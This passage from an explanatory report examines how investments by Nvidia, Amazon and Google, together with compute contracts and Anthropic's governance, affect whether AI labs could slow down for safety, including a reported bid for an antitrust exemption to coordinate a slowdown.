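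Nvidia's investments show that suppliers fund other AI companies too. If all $30 billion it promised OpenAI fell within the nine months Osmonbekov describes, about $28 billion went elsewhere. Some of that was for Anthropic, but the rest could help newer companies compete. Like Anthropic, those companies would then start out with a supplier as a shareholder.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, worries more about what happens if the boom ends. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), he compares AI with the American railroads and warns that dominant companies could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. Amazon would be well placed to do this because its cloud business is very profitable and it already knows both labs well. Anthropic's founders could refuse to sell while the company had money, but their 50.1% of the votes would help them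 less if it could not pay its bills.

### Could a lab slow down for safety?

Anthropic's governance gives it some freedom to put safety before growth. Neither Amazon nor Google can vote out directors who delay a model's release, and the trust can choose directors who support a delay. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to consider its public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns.

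Anthropic's contracts would make a long pause in training expensive. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has to pay Amazon and Google at least the agreed minimum "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic's first filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Its computing bills for the year after September slightly exceed a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It has enough cash to pause training for several months while it keeps selling its current models. But if competitors' models improved and its customers left, it would still owe most of its computing bills.

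Some funding terms also reward growth. Google can tie some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose that funding if a delay reduced its sales. If the secret milestone in Amazon's deal with OpenAI was technical, OpenAI had a financial reason to reach it sooner until Amazon paid early.

A lab that slowed down would lose fewer customers if its rivals slowed down too. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from competition.

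Amazon is poorly placed to make such a slowdown easier, because it has little formal control over either lab and AWS earns more when both use more computing. In theory, though, a shared investor could help, since it loses less when one of its labs falls behind the other.
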